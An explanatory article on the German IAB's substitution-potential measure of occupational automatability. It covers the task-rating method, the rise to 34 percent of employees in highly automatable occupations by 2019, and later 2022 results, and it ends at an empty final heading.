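# The IAB's 2021 Update of Substitution Potentials: A Third of German Employees in Highly Automatable Occupations

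## What is a substitution potential, and how does the IAB calculate it?

A substitution potential is the share of an occupation's core tasks that computers or computer-controlled machines on the market at a given date could do fully automatically. The measure comes from the Institute for Employment Research in Nuremberg (IAB, after its German name), which is part of Germany's Federal Employment Agency and has been an independent special office since 2004, according to the IAB's *Legal notices and terms*. Two of its researchers, Katharina Dengler (who now publishes as Katharina Grienberger) and Britta Matthes, produced the first figures for the technology of 2013, and the institute has updated them every three years. The figures for 2019 appeared in July 2021 in a short brief, *Folgen des technologischen Wandels für den Arbeitsmarkt* ("Consequences of technological change for the labour market").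 In it, Dengler and Matthes (2021) put 34 percent of employees in occupations with a substitution potential above 70 percent.

### The American estimate behind the series

The IAB began the series in response to a US estimate. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in *The Future of Employment* that computer-controlled machines could replace about 47 percent of US employees within ten to twenty years. Other economists soon applied the US values to Germany and estimated 59 percent, or 42 percent with a somewhat different method.

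In *Folgen der Digitalisierung für die Arbeitswelt*, the first brief of the series, published in December 2015, Dengler and Matthes argued that it was unsound to apply the US forecast to Germany. The United States employs more graduates and managers and fewer clerks and craft workers, and occupations with the same name may involve different tasks in the two countries. Dengler and Matthes also distrusted the forecast itself, since technology experts usually greatly overestimate the effects of technological change. They recommended finding out what machines can already do before speculating about the future.

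The two methods differ more than their similar-sounding results suggest. As Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn explain in *Digitalization and the Future of Work* (2019), Frey and Osborne held a workshop with machine-learning experts and labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They trained an algorithm on those labels, using nine indicators of the tasks in each occupation, and extrapolated to all 702 occupations in a US database. The algorithm gave each occupation a probability, which is strictly speaking the chance that the experts would have called it automatable if they had discussed it at the workshop. Frey and Osborne classed occupations with a probability of 70 percent or more as high risk, and 47 percent of US workers were in such occupations.

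Dengler and Matthes rate individual tasks instead of whole occupations, using technology already on sale as the standard, and calculate the share of tasks a machine could do. They kept the 70 percent mark, citing Frey and Osborne in the 2015 brief for treating values above it as a very high risk, but they apply it to a different scale. A German occupation at 75 percent might have four core tasks, three of which a machine could do, while an American occupation at 75 percent has a three-in-four chance of being labelled "automatable". The German 34 percent and the American 47 percent are therefore based on different quantities.

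Rating tasks solves only some of the problems with such estimates. Arntz and colleagues (Melanie Arntz has since become vice director of the IAB) consider the 47 percent far too high because people in the same occupation do different things. Using survey data on what individual workers do, they found that only 9 percent of US workers had automatable jobs. When they assigned every worker the median tasks of their occupation, the share rose to 38 percent. The IAB uses one task list per occupation, so its figures don't reflect differences between workers in the same occupation either. The methods differ too much to use the US gap to correct the German figure, but the gap does indicate that leaving out these differences can matter a good deal.

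### From task lists to a percentage

The IAB calculates substitution potentials from BERUFENET, the Federal Employment Agency's online database of German occupations, which mainly serves careers advice and job placement. It covers about 4,000 occupations and about 8,000 tasks. Occupational experts working for the agency use training regulations and job advertisements to decide which tasks are central to each occupation. Only these core tasks enter the calculation. For example, the IAB's *Frequently Asked Questions (F.A.Q.)* lists making dough as a core task for bakers and decorating cakes as one of the "other tasks", which may matter only in a small proportion of jobs.

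The IAB's own work starts with rating each task. Three coders independently research whether a computer or computer-controlled machine exists that could carry out the task fully automatically, and answer yes or no. Buch and Stöckmann, who applied the 2019 ratings to Hamburg in *Entwicklung der Substituierbarkeitspotenziale auf dem Hamburger Arbeitsmarkt zwischen 2013 und 2019* (2021), stress that technical feasibility is the only criterion. Cost, law and ethics may well keep a person in the job, but they don't affect the rating.

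A task counts as substitutable only if a machine can do all of it and the technology is ready for regular use. In the first round, "sorting products" and "calculating" qualified, but "managing" and "advising" did not, because computers could only support the people doing them. In 2015 Dengler and Matthes knew about self-driving cars and lorries but still rated driving as not substitutable, because the vehicles were only partly autonomous, ran only in tests on certain routes, and could not cope with roadworks or accidents. Buch and Stöckmann report that bus drivers still had a substitution potential of zero in 2019.

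The potential of an occupation is then a simple fraction:

substitution potential = (number of substitutable core tasks ÷ number of all core tasks) × 100

The IAB calls a substitution potential low if it is up to 30 percent, medium if it is above 30 and up to 70 percent, and high if it is above 70 percent. Buch and Stöckmann show the calculation for the warehouse logistics specialist, a skilled occupation with eleven core tasks, including order picking, packing, shipping and using warehouse management systems.

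| Rating round | Substitutable core tasks | Substitution potential | Newly substitutable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 5 of 11 | 45% (medium) | – |
| 2016 | 8 of 11 | 73% (high) | checking incoming goods; loading and unloading; stock control |
| 2019 | 9 of 11 | 82% (high) | drawing up loading plans |

The list of eleven tasks stayed the same throughout, and only the coders' ratings of whether machines could do them changed. A single rating can move an occupation into a different band. Seven tasks out of eleven make 64 percent and eight make 73, so warehouse specialists would have stayed in the medium band in 2016 if the coders had answered "no" for any one of the three tasks newly rated "yes". Each rating changes the score more when the list is shorter. An occupation with two core tasks can only score 0, 50 or 100 percent.

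The IAB uses a plain average to combine single occupations into an occupational type, and weights by employment only when it combines types into larger groups. Kropp, Theuer and Fritzsche (2026), in *Sachsen-Anhalt im Strukturwandel*, give an example from the 2022 ratings. A shorthand typist has two core tasks, both substitutable, so the substitution potential is 100 percent. An audio typist has four, two of them substitutable, so the potential is 50 percent. The official classification puts both occupations in one type, which therefore gets 75 percent. The IAB sorts the roughly 1,200 types into 14 occupational segments by similarity of tasks and skills, and weights each type within a segment by its number of employees. The typists, some 42,000 people, have little influence on their segment of 4.3 million, which has a potential of 69.4 percent for Germany. The same ratings give 69.0 percent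 for the state of Saxony-Anhalt, where the mix of occupations is slightly different.

The 34 percent is a different kind of aggregate, the share of 33.5 million employees subject to social insurance who work in occupations with a substitution potential above 70 percent. It counts every employee in an occupation at 71 percent but none in an occupation at 69 percent. It excludes the self-employed and civil servants. Jost and Seibert (2021), who restate the national results in *Potenzielle Auswirkungen der fortschreitenden Digitalisierung auf den Arbeitsmarkt in Berlin und Brandenburg*, note that it also omits about 275,000 employees, or 0.8 percent, because information on their occupation or its potential is missing.

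### "Routine" means substitutable

IAB publications often call the same percentage the "routine share" of an occupation, which can mislead readers. In labour economics, a routine task follows well-defined rules that a programmer can turn into an algorithm. Arntz and colleagues use the word this way, and give bookkeepers, clerical assistants and production workers as examples of people who did much routine work. In the IAB's first brief, Dengler and Matthes stayed close to that meaning, writing of tasks that computers could do "according to programmable rules".

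By the 2019 round, the link was gone. Buch and Stöckmann define a routine task only as one that a machine could technically take over, so a difficult task becomes "routine" as soon as a product that can do it reaches the market. Jost and Seibert use both senses of the word in one report. They describe routine work as procedures that repeat regularly and observe that technology can increasingly replace complex non-routine work as well, but then label the resulting percentages "routine shares".

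The subtitle of the 2021 brief refers to more complex tasks that machines could increasingly perform, and Jost and Seibert name engineering design and administrative casework among the activities that the newer technologies affect. *Technologischer Wandel und Löhne* (Bachmann, Demir and colleagues, 2026) still equates a high share of routine tasks with a high substitution potential, and illustrates routine work with data entry and simple manufacturing. Readers with those examples in mind may misread the one-third figure as meaning that a third of German employees do monotonous jobs.

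### Weak points of the measurement

The IAB divides one count of tasks by another, which gives every task the same weight. It assumes that all tasks take equal time because it has no data on how long people typically spend on each. Buch and Stöckmann acknowledge that this makes the potential too high where the substitutable tasks take less time than the others, and too low where they take more. Suppose the two tasks that machines could not do in a warehouse in 2019 fill half of one specialist's day. Machines could then take over half of that person's working time instead of 82 percent, and the job would drop from the high band to the medium one. Such errors may partly cancel out across thousands of occupations, but the method doesn't ensure this.

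Because the rating is yes-or-no, a bus driver's assistance systems leave the potential at zero, as does software that helps a manager without replacing the manager. The measure therefore doesn't capture much of the change that technology brings to work, and a low potential doesn't mean that an occupation has stayed the same.

The potential can also overstate what machines can do, because being able to automate each task separately does not mean that a machine can do the whole job. The iwd, the news service of the employer-funded German Economic Institute, raised this objection in *Mensch oder Maschine?* (2019) about mechatronics technicians, whose potential the IAB had put at 100 percent for 2016. It conceded that some of their tasks were surely automatable, but argued that a person is needed to combine them into a sensible whole and to help the robots in non-standard situations. It also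 pointed to rising employment in the occupation, which is an objection to reading the potential as a forecast but not to the rating itself.

Kropp and colleagues acknowledge that some individual judgments about whether a task is substitutable are open to criticism, since "packing" may mean one thing for a confectionery specialist and another for a dock worker. The ratings for typists are odder, because shorthand counts as substitutable and typing does not. Kropp and colleagues still consider the procedure robust overall. They cite its broad agreement with a measure from a US study and the good fit between recent changes in the potentials and an indicator of AI's influence on occupations. This evidence is reasonable support for the ranking of occupations and the direction of change, but weaker support for the exact levels, which determine which occupations are above 70 percent.

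The IAB's Job-Futuromat website addresses the problem of unequal time spent on tasks. It began in 2016 as part of a theme week on the future of work at the public broadcaster ARD. The data journalist Björn Schwentker devised the concept, and the IAB and the Federal Employment Agency's statisticians supplied the data. Visitors look up an occupation and see which of its tasks a machine could do. They can remove core tasks they don't do in their own job, add others, and use sliders to set how often they do each one, from never (a weight of zero) to permanently (a weight of one). The site then recalculates the percentage for their job.

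The formula the IAB prints for this step does not quite match its explanation. It weights the automatable tasks by frequency but divides by an unweighted count of the selected tasks. For a job with only two tasks, both automatable, one at full weight and the other at half, this gives (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2, or 75 percent. But the IAB also states that the sliders have no influence when all tasks are automatable, so the result should be 100 percent. Dividing by the sum of the frequencies, 1.5, would give that result, and is presumably what the tool does. The national figures, including the 34 percent, still count every core task equally.

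## How many employees are affected, and why did the share rise so fast?

At the end of 2019, 11.34 million of 33.5 million employees (33.9 percent) worked in occupations with a high substitution potential, up from 7.95 million in 2016 and 4.41 million in 2013. A chart from the 2021 brief, the IAB's *Betroffenheit der sozialversicherungspflichtig Beschäftigten vom Substituierbarkeitspotenzial der Berufe*, also shows the medium and low groups.

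| Substitution potential | 2013 | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (above 70%) | 4.41 million (15%) | 7.95 million (25%) | 11.34 million (34%) |
| Medium (above 30 to 70%) | 13.19 million (45%) | 14.65 million (46%) | 13.59 million (41%) |
| Low (0 to 30%) | 11.80 million (40%) | 8.98 million (28%) | 8.53 million (25%) |
| All employees | 29.4 million | 31.6 million | 33.5 million |

The high group grew by about 3.5 million employees between 2013 and 2016 and 3.4 million between 2016 and 2019. In the first period, the low group lost 2.8 million employees and the medium group grew. In the second, the low group lost less than half a million and the medium group lost about a million.

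The chart's German title describes employees as *betroffen* ("affected"), which overstates what was measured. An employer of someone in the high group may own none of the machines, and machines could seldom do the whole job. In Hamburg, Buch and Stöckmann count 285,700 employees in the high group, but only about 11,800 of them, or 1.2 percent of the city's employees, work in occupations where machines could do practically everything, such as proofreading limited to spelling, grammar and typography. Another 36,000 Hamburg employees work in occupations with a potential of zero, such as hairdressing and orchestra conducting.

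The 34 percent is the share of employees in highly automatable occupations. The share of work that machines could do is higher. The IAB's 2021 report on Saxony-Anhalt puts the average potential there at 50.6 percent, 1.6 points below the German value, so the national average was about 52 percent.

### Are more complex tasks becoming automatable?

Dengler and Matthes support their subtitle's claim about more complex tasks by comparing four requirement levels, which are based on the training an occupation normally requires. Helpers need at most one year of vocational training, and skilled workers need at least two. Specialists need a master craftsman's or technician's certificate or a bachelor's degree, and experts need at least four years of university study.

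In the next table, the 2019 averages and the changes since 2016 come from the IAB's *Substituierbarkeitspotenziale nach Anforderungsniveau*, another chart from the brief. The earlier averages come from Jost and Seibert, and the numbers in the high group come from Buch and Stöckmann.

| Requirement level | Average potential 2013 | 2016 | 2019 | Change 2016–2019, in points | In the high group 2016 | In the high group 2019 |
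|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers | 45.8% | 58.2% | 58.9% | +0.7 | 2.31 million (48.2%) | 2.39 million (46.4%) |
| Skilled workers | 45.7% | 53.8% | 58.1% | +4.3 | 5.03 million (26.9%) | 8.13 million (41.6%) |
| Specialists | 33.4% | 40.0% | 44.6% | +4.6 | 0.59 million (14.6%) | 0.72 million (16.8%) |
| Experts | 18.8% | 24.4% | 26.1% | +1.8 | 0.02 million (0.6%) | 0.10 million (2.3%) |

In the first update, helpers had the largest increase, more than 12 percentage points. In the second, they had almost none, while skilled workers and specialists gained over 4 points each. Buch and Stöckmann attribute this shift mainly to the kind of technology that reached the market between the two updates.

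Following the brief, Jost and Seibert describe five such technologies. Blockchains are shared records that are very hard to falsify. They could let people sell, rent or lease things without a bank or land registry, which affects tasks in sales and distribution. Realistic virtual reality lets engineers try out a production plant before anyone builds it. A "digital twin" simulates a whole product or process, including its costs and supply chain, so it affects process management and financial control. Algorithmic decision-making uses a company's data on stock, orders and staff to make decisions without a person, which affects administration and casework. 3D printing moved from prototypes into series production and now works with glass, metal, medicines and chocolate. In its next brief, the IAB (2024) stressed the role of AI in two of these, the simulations and the autonomous decisions.

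The figures support the subtitle better for the middle skill levels than for the top one. Experts' substitution potential rose by only 1.8 points, after 5.6 in the previous round, and was still by far the lowest. "More complex" here mostly means more complex than a helper's work. Some of the technologies may also be further from everyday use than a "yes" rating suggests. Jost and Seibert note that autonomous decisions face high ethical hurdles and that it is not yet clear how much autonomy people will give algorithms.

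Skilled workers affect the overall share most because there are so many of them. The number of employees in occupations with high substitution potential grew by 3.4 million between 2016 and 2019, and skilled workers accounted for 3.1 million of that increase.

### Four possible causes

Buch and Stöckmann consider four possible reasons for a rise in substitution potentials: changed task lists, new occupations, shifts in employment, and tasks that machines can now do. They attribute the rise to the last one because the other three tend to lower the potentials or have little effect.

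The Federal Employment Agency's experts change an occupation's task list by dropping or adding core tasks. Between 2016 and 2019 they seldom dropped any, but they added tasks that machines could not do, such as customer advice, to the core tasks of several occupations. More than 200 tasks were new to the entire database, including agile project management and usability testing, but only 27 of them became a core task in any occupation.

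The chief pilot is an extreme case. In 2013 the occupation had five core tasks, two of them substitutable, so its substitution potential was 40 percent. The tasks were the same in 2016, but the coders judged that a machine could now fly the aircraft, and the potential rose to 60 percent. By 2019 the experts had removed four of the five tasks, including flying, navigation and radio communication. They kept one, supervision and management, and added two, planning the use of resources and flight operations. Machines could do none of these three, so the potential fell to zero.

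An occupation's substitution potential can fall because of automation that has already happened. Buch and Stöckmann explain that a task may disappear from job advertisements and training regulations because machines now do it. The series is therefore a poor record of how much work machines have taken over.

New occupations also lower the average, since they often arise in response to new technology and consist largely of work that machines can't yet do. The 2019 database contains 30 occupations that did not exist in 2016. One is the e-commerce clerk, who helps choose an online shop's range, buys goods and presents them on websites and social media. Machines could do four of the clerk's eleven core tasks, which gives a substitution potential of 36 percent.

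Employment usually grew faster in occupations with low substitution potential. The number of helpers in highly substitutable occupations rose slightly between 2016 and 2019, but their share of all helpers fell because other helper jobs grew more. Some highly substitutable occupations grew faster than average. The number of warehouse logistics specialists, for example, grew by 23.3 percent from 2012, against 14.3 percent for all occupations.

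Judging roughly from the national totals, employment growth explains only a small part of the increase. If the high group of 2016 had grown at the same rate as total employment, it would have gained half a million employees and reached about 8.4 million in 2019. It actually gained 3.4 million. Nearly all the remaining increase must come from occupations that crossed the 70 percent line.

This leaves the new ratings as the main cause. The argument by elimination is convincing, but it doesn't separate new technology from changes in the coders' judgment. A task changes from "no" to "yes" when the coders find a suitable product that they did not find three years earlier. Usually the product will be new, but the coders may also have searched better or read the task differently.

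### How the 70 percent line speeds up the rise

The average potential rose more slowly after 2016 at every requirement level, but the share of employees in the high group kept rising almost as fast as before, because that share depends on how many employees are in occupations above the cut-off. In Saxony-Anhalt, the average rose by 8.6 percentage points in the first update and 3.3 in the second, while the share in the high group rose by 10.0 and then 7.6 points.

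If one more of an occupation's eleven core tasks is judged automatable, its substitution potential can rise from 64 to 73 percent, which moves everyone in it into the high group. If that occupation employs a tenth of the workforce and nothing else changes, the average potential of all employees rises by 0.9 points, but the share in the high group rises by 10 points. An occupation's potential can also rise without changing the share. Warehouse logistics specialists went from 73 to 82 percent in 2019, but this did not affect the share because they were already in the high group.

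Something similar happened in Hamburg. The average potential of its skilled workers rose by 5.3 points between 2016 and 2019, from 52.5 to 57.8 percent, and their share in the high group almost doubled, from 20.2 to 39.6 percent. Buch and Stöckmann trace a large part of this to one task. The coders newly rated "correspondence" as substitutable, which raised the potential of skilled office and secretarial workers to 79 percent and moved about 60,000 people into the high group. The IAB's 2024 brief mentions that by 2019 bots already composed texts by choosing the most probable next word, which may be why the rating changed. Forwarding and logistics clerks, another 8,500 people, entered the high group with a potential of 71 percent after the coders changed their rating of "planning distribution systems".

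The 60,000 office workers make up 51 percent of the increase in Hamburg's high group. Without them, the city's share in 2019 would have been about 22 percent instead of 28.3. Jost and Seibert count 84,189 employees in the same occupation in Berlin, equal to 57 percent of the increase there, and 32,986 in Brandenburg, equal to 47 percent. The national proportion is probably similar, since Brandenburg has a smaller share of office jobs than Germany as a whole and still comes close to half.

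Much of the jump from 25 to 34 percent appears to depend on whether a computer could handle correspondence fully automatically in 2019. The IAB's coders may well have been right about that, but the example suggests that the increase came more from a few large occupations being reclassified as highly automatable than from a broad advance across the labour market. It also complicates the claim about more complex tasks, because office correspondence is not the kind of work usually associated with digital twins and blockchains.

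### Differences between states and between men and women

The IAB applies the same ratings everywhere in Germany, so regional differences can only come from the mix of occupations. A map in the brief, *Hohes Substituierbarkeitspotenzial in den Bundesländern 2019*, shows that Saarland has the highest share of employees in highly automatable occupations, at 38.6 percent, followed by Thuringia and Baden-Württemberg. Berlin has the lowest share, at 22.6 percent, followed by Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania and Hamburg.

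Industry explains most of this pattern. Nearly 23 percent of Saarland's employees work in manufacturing and technical production occupations, where substitution potentials are very high, compared with about 10 percent in Berlin. Berlin has more people in social, cultural and IT occupations, and its universities, ministries and company headquarters employ many experts. In Rhineland-Palatinate, where the affected share is 36.1 percent, transport and logistics play a large part.

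The share also varies widely within states. In Brandenburg it is 29.5 percent overall, but Jost and Seibert find 22.3 percent in the city of Potsdam and 41.5 percent in the district of Teltow-Fläming, which has many technical production and logistics jobs. The gap between these two places is wider than the gap between Saarland and Berlin.

Men are more likely than women to work in highly substitutable occupations. In 2019, 39 percent of male employees (7.1 of 18.0 million) and 27 percent of female employees (4.2 of 15.5 million) did so. These figures come from *Substituierbarkeitspotenziale von Frauen und Männern 2013–2022* (Pfahl and Unrau 2024), which used IAB data for the gender data portal of the WSI, a research institute close to the trade unions. The gap is smaller for the average share of tasks that machines could do, which is 55 percent in men's jobs and 49 percent in women's, according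 to *Substituierbarkeitspotenziale nach Anforderungsniveau 2019* (Pfahl and Unrau 2023). This gap is widest among helpers, at 67 percent for men and 51 percent for women.

The difference between men and women also comes from the mix of occupations, since the measure assigns the same potential to everyone in an occupation. Men work much more often in manufacturing, and women in health care and social services. In some fields, women have the higher average potential. Among Berlin's employees in business management and organisation, Jost and Seibert report an average of 66.5 percent for women and 51.1 percent for men, presumably because more of the women are office clerks and more of the men are managers.

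The gap between the sexes narrowed quickly. Between 2016 and 2019, the share in the high group rose from 15 to 27 percent among women and from 34 to 39 percent among men. The group gained about 1.9 million women and 1.4 million men. This fits the large role of office work in the update. Pfahl and Unrau likewise point to administrative and clerical tasks, which women often do, and warn against concluding that digital technology will continue to affect women less than men.

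## Which occupations rose most, and did the pattern last?

Substitution potentials rose in 13 of the IAB's 14 occupational segments between 2016 and 2019, but the largest increases were not in the segments with the highest levels. The potential in security occupations rose by 21.5 percentage points but remained about 10 points below the average for all employees. Manufacturing occupations still had the highest potential, 83.8 percent, though it rose by only one point.

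The table ranks the segments by their increase, as does the chart *Substituierbarkeitspotenziale nach Berufssegmenten* in the IAB's 2021 brief. The changes up to 2019 come from Jost and Seibert. The 2022 levels come from the next brief in the series, by Grienberger (formerly Dengler), Matthes and Wiebke Paulus (IAB, 2024). The last column is the difference between the two levels.

| Occupational segment | 2019 | Change 2016–2019, in points | 2022 | Change 2019–2022, in points |
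|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 41.7% | +21.5 | 42.5% | +0.8 |
| Trade | 60.2% | +10.8 | 65.9% | +5.7 |
| Cleaning | 44.5% | +5.9 | 45.4% | +0.9 |
| Business management and organisation | 62.9% | +5.7 | 68.0% | +5.1 |
| Agriculture, forestry and horticulture | 48.7% | +4.4 | 50.3% | +1.6 |
| Food and hospitality | 44.2% | +4.3 | 49.5% | +5.3 |
| Business services | 63.2% | +3.7 | 66.5% | +3.3 |
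| IT and science services | 42.4% | +3.0 | 52.5% | +10.1 |
| Technical production | 72.2% | +2.6 | 74.8% | +2.6 |
| Health | 23.4% | +2.1 | 26.5% | +3.1 |
| Construction | 38.4% | +2.0 | 42.5% | +4.1 |
| Transport and logistics | 57.5% | +1.1 | 61.2% | +3.7 |
| Manufacturing | 83.8% | +1.0 | 87.9% | +4.1 |
| Social and cultural services | 13.0% | −0.4 | 13.5% | +0.5 |

Manufacturing here means extracting raw materials and making products from glass, ceramics, plastic or paper, while technical production covers vehicles, machines and industrial plant. Buch and Stöckmann suspect that manufacturing barely moved because, once machines can do most tasks, each further one is harder and more expensive to automate. In *Digitalisierung in der Arbeitswelt*, a report on Bavaria, Eigenhüller, Fetsch and colleagues (2021) add that technology may advance in jumps. The 2022 figures fit the second explanation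 better, since manufacturing then gained another 4.1 points from an even higher level. Transport and logistics also rose in a jump. In Hamburg, the segment went from 39.3 to 58.7 percent in the first update, then only to 60.2 percent in the second.

Social and cultural services had the lowest potential throughout. Buch and Stöckmann attribute a similar small decline in Hamburg to faster employment growth in the segment's least automatable occupations. The largest of these is childcare. In Thuringia, skilled childcare workers make up a third of the segment and have a potential of 4.2 percent, according to *Digitalisierung schreitet voran* (Kropp, Theuer and Fritzsche 2021).

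### Guards and retail clerks

The substitution potential of Hamburg's security occupations rose from 8.8 percent in 2013 to 18.3 percent in 2016 and 41.8 percent in 2019. Buch and Stöckmann attribute much of the increase after 2016 to guards who protect buildings and sites, because the coders now rated most of their tasks as substitutable. Eigenhüller and colleagues list monitoring, site protection and checking people among these tasks. They describe networked building systems that let fewer staff monitor and control a building, drones that monitor large company premises and events, and mobile devices that issue and check tickets at entrances and airports.

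Not all of these examples fit the IAB's criterion, under which a task counts only if a machine can do all of it. Eigenhüller and colleagues write that drones reduce the number of guards a site needs, so presumably some guards stay. Savings in staff alone would not justify a "yes", though the coders may have had more complete systems in mind.

The jump in security probably did little to raise the share of employees in highly automatable occupations to 34 percent. Kropp and colleagues report substitution potentials of 47.0 percent for skilled guards and 55.6 percent for guards at helper level, so both groups were still in the medium band. Both figures also cover people who protect valuables or other people, which may be why they are lower than "most tasks" would suggest. Security is also a small segment. Jost and Seibert count about 29,000 security employees in Berlin, or 2 percent of the city's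 total, compared with 140,000 in trade, or 9 percent.

Trade had a smaller increase, but the consequences were larger. The coders newly rated the core task "selling" as substitutable, and Buch and Stöckmann report that this moved retail clerks of almost all specialisations into the high group. In Berlin, skilled sales staff for clothing, leather goods and sports equipment were among the ten largest highly automatable occupations in 2019, with 7,189 employees. Pfahl and Unrau (2024), in *Substituierbarkeitspotenziale nach Berufssegmenten 2022*, still placed retail clerks in the high group, with a substitution potential of 80 percent.

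Eigenhüller and colleagues explain the rise in trade differently, mainly through purchasing. They describe systems that make purchasing decisions, software that does much of the bookkeeping and cost accounting, and warehouse systems that can handle incoming goods fully automatically. These technologies may have contributed to the segment's average, but they have less to do with the work of someone who serves customers in a shop.

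Rating "selling" as substitutable is reasonable if the word means only the transaction, because an online shop can complete a sale without a salesperson. The Federal Employment Agency's database lists customer advice as a separate task, which the coders rated as not substitutable. In a shoe shop, however, selling and advising are hard to separate, and the transaction may be the shortest part of the conversation. The calculation still gives both tasks the same weight.

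### How much depends on one rating?

Kropp and colleagues count about 3,500 different core tasks in 4,300 occupations, with an average of 7.5 and a maximum of 27 per occupation. Changing the rating of one task therefore moves the substitution potential of an occupation with 7.5 core tasks by about 13 percentage points. Each core task appears in about nine occupations on average, and a common one like "selling" presumably appears in many more, so a single rating decision can change the potential of many occupations at once.

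The 80 percent figure for retail clerks implies that their number of core tasks is a multiple of five. Changing "selling" back to "no" would reduce the potential to 60 percent if there are five tasks and to 70 percent if there are ten. Either value would return the clerks to the medium band. With 15 tasks, they would stay just above that band.

Window cleaners had the most extreme rise, from 0 to 100 percent, because the coders rated their only core task, cleaning glass, as automatable for the first time in 2019. Only 5,600 employees in Germany work as skilled window cleaners, so this hardly affected the national figures. The cleaning segment's potential depends heavily on one occupation, helper-level cleaners. These 687,000 people make up almost 80 percent of the segment's employees and have a potential of 47.6 percent. Without them, the segment's potential would be more than 11 percentage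 points lower.

Adding a task to an occupation's list can affect its substitution potential just as much. All three core tasks of the fitter, including electrical assembly and metal assembly, counted as automatable in 2013 and 2016. By 2019 the database also listed "assembly of components", which the coders rated as not automatable, and the potential fell from 100 to 75 percent. It is not obvious why a machine could do the first two kinds of assembly but not the third.

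Across all tasks, the change was much more gradual. Kropp and colleagues put the automatable share at just under 40 percent in 2013, just over 46 percent in 2016 and almost 50 percent in 2019. The rise of less than 4 points between 2016 and 2019 fits better with a limited number of new ratings, some of which happened to affect tasks central to large occupations, than with sudden automation of the work of guards and shop assistants.

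The ranking of segments by level of substitution potential is therefore more trustworthy than their ranking by increase, and the 2022 results support this. The six segments with the highest potentials in 2019 were also the top six in 2022, and health and social services were still at the bottom. But the ranking by increase changed completely. Security, which had risen most in the previous round, gained less than one point.

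### Which technologies did the 2019 round add?

The 2016 round covered mobile robots that work alongside people, self-learning algorithms, and early uses of 3D printing and virtual reality. For 2019, the IAB added blockchain, realistic virtual reality, digital twins, automated decision-making and 3D printing in series production.

Blockchain was already familiar from Bitcoin, but its range of uses was new. Kropp and colleagues give the example of a leased tractor. Sensors record whether the tractor is driving to a field or working on it, and the system automatically bills the farmer at a different rate for each. Jost and Seibert write that blockchain could also bypass collecting societies, the intermediaries that license music and pass on the fees.

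Jost and Seibert consider digital twins particularly useful for large building projects, because a twin can simulate a plant's construction, start-up and later operation. The tasks 3D printing could take over are more varied, ranging from precision engineering to making glass apparatus and dentures. The IAB's Job-Futuromat website also lists 3D printing for metalworkers, who could print parts of a railing.

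These five technologies only partly match the segments that rose most. Automated decisions affect casework and administration, which fits the 5.7-point rise in business management and organisation, and blockchain may have influenced the new rating of "selling". But planning software should have affected construction and the sciences, which rose by only 2 and 3 points. The five do not include the security technologies that Eigenhüller and colleagues describe, such as drones and networked buildings, or the specialised robots that Kropp and colleagues discuss for cleaning floors, walls and windows. Kropp and colleagues note that the pandemic boosted digital cleaning technology, although many of the underlying products already existed.

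### What changed in the 2022 round?

The 2022 round reversed the pattern among requirement levels. In the 2019 round, skilled workers and specialists gained most, and experts gained only 1.8 points. From 2019 to 2022, potential rose more at higher levels, by 3.5 points for skilled workers (to 61.6 percent), 5.1 for specialists (to 49.7) and 9.7 for experts (to 35.8). Helpers fell by 1.8 points to 57.1 percent, but the IAB attributes this to a revision of the occupational classification and considers their potential roughly unchanged. Experts still had the lowest potential, though by a smaller margin than in 2019.

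The IAB names generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, as the main cause. IT and science services had the largest increase of any segment, 10 percentage points, because the raters now considered programming substitutable. Earlier, the segment's potential had fallen slightly in Hamburg between 2013 and 2019, and from 41 to 38 percent in Bavaria.

Language and image generators changed the scores of many other occupations. The potential of radio and television announcers rose from 14 to 43 percent, that of journalists and writers from 20 to 40 percent, and that of fashion designers from 50 to 88 percent. Fashion designers belong to the manufacturing segment, so part of the new increase there came from creative work rather than factory machines. Dubbing actors were one of the very few occupations to reach 100 percent. Despite such cases, the potential of the social and cultural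 segment hardly changed, because most of its employees work in education and social care, which includes occupations such as nursery teaching, whose potential Pfahl and Unrau put at zero.

Of the 4,316 occupations in both the 2019 and the 2022 lists, 2,234 kept exactly the same potential. The 2022 list added more than 280 new occupations, including machine learning engineers and solar panel fitters, compared with 30 in the previous round. About 40 disappeared, mostly because their tasks had changed so much that the occupations needed new names.

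The share of employees in highly automatable occupations rose by 4 percentage points to 38 percent, or 13.03 million of 34.4 million. The IAB calls this increase moderate compared with the 10 and 9 points of the earlier rounds. But the number of employees in occupations with low substitution potential fell faster than before. It dropped by less than half a million between 2016 and 2019, then by almost 1.5 million in the next three years, to 21 percent of all employees. Generative AI raised the substitution potential of many occupations that had started far below the 70 percent threshold, so much of its effect doesn't appear in the 38 percent figure.

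### Software developers and bus drivers

Software developers at expert level had a potential of 11 percent in 2019. They were among the ten largest occupations with low potential in Berlin, where they numbered 15,487. The 2021 brief gave a much higher average of 42.4 percent for their segment, "IT and science services", because the segment also includes chemical and pharmaceutical production, where skilled workers had a potential of 97.5 percent.

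Three years later, the potential of occupations such as software developer had risen by about 30 points to roughly 40 percent, which is in the medium band. The IAB pointed out that programming was only one of many tasks in these jobs, that the generated code still contained many errors, and that good results depended on well-written instructions. Its first brief had not counted vehicles that could not cope with roadworks, and by that standard "yes" was a generous rating for programming in 2022. The rating looks much less generous in late 2026, when AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. The 2019 figure for developers is therefore badly out of date, and the 2022 figure is probably too low.

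Driving has taken longer to automate. In 2019, bus drivers had a substitution potential of zero because driverless vehicles were still being tested, while truck drivers had a potential of 33.3 percent. Pfahl and Unrau report the same 33 percent for professional drivers in the 2022 ratings. Driverless cars have since moved beyond testing, at least in the United States. Fortune reported in November 2026 that those of Waymo, a sister company of Google, give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. They still have trouble with roadworks, and California barred them from freeways that month after several drove into a construction closure.

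The coders could still defend a "no" for both buses and 40-tonne trucks, because a driverless taxi service in selected cities does not prove that a machine can drive either one on any route. Truck drivers make up 18 percent of Thuringia's transport and logistics employees. If the coders judged another third of these drivers' core tasks to be substitutable, the segment's potential there would rise by about 6 points, more than five times the national increase between 2016 and 2019.

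The IAB updates its ratings every three years, and the next update covers the technology of 2025. The institute's 2026 report on Saxony-Anhalt still used the 2022 ratings. The first brief appeared two years after the date it assessed, and the most recent one about 15 months after, so with a similar delay the 2025 figures would appear in 2027.

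## Does a high substitution potential mean that jobs will disappear?

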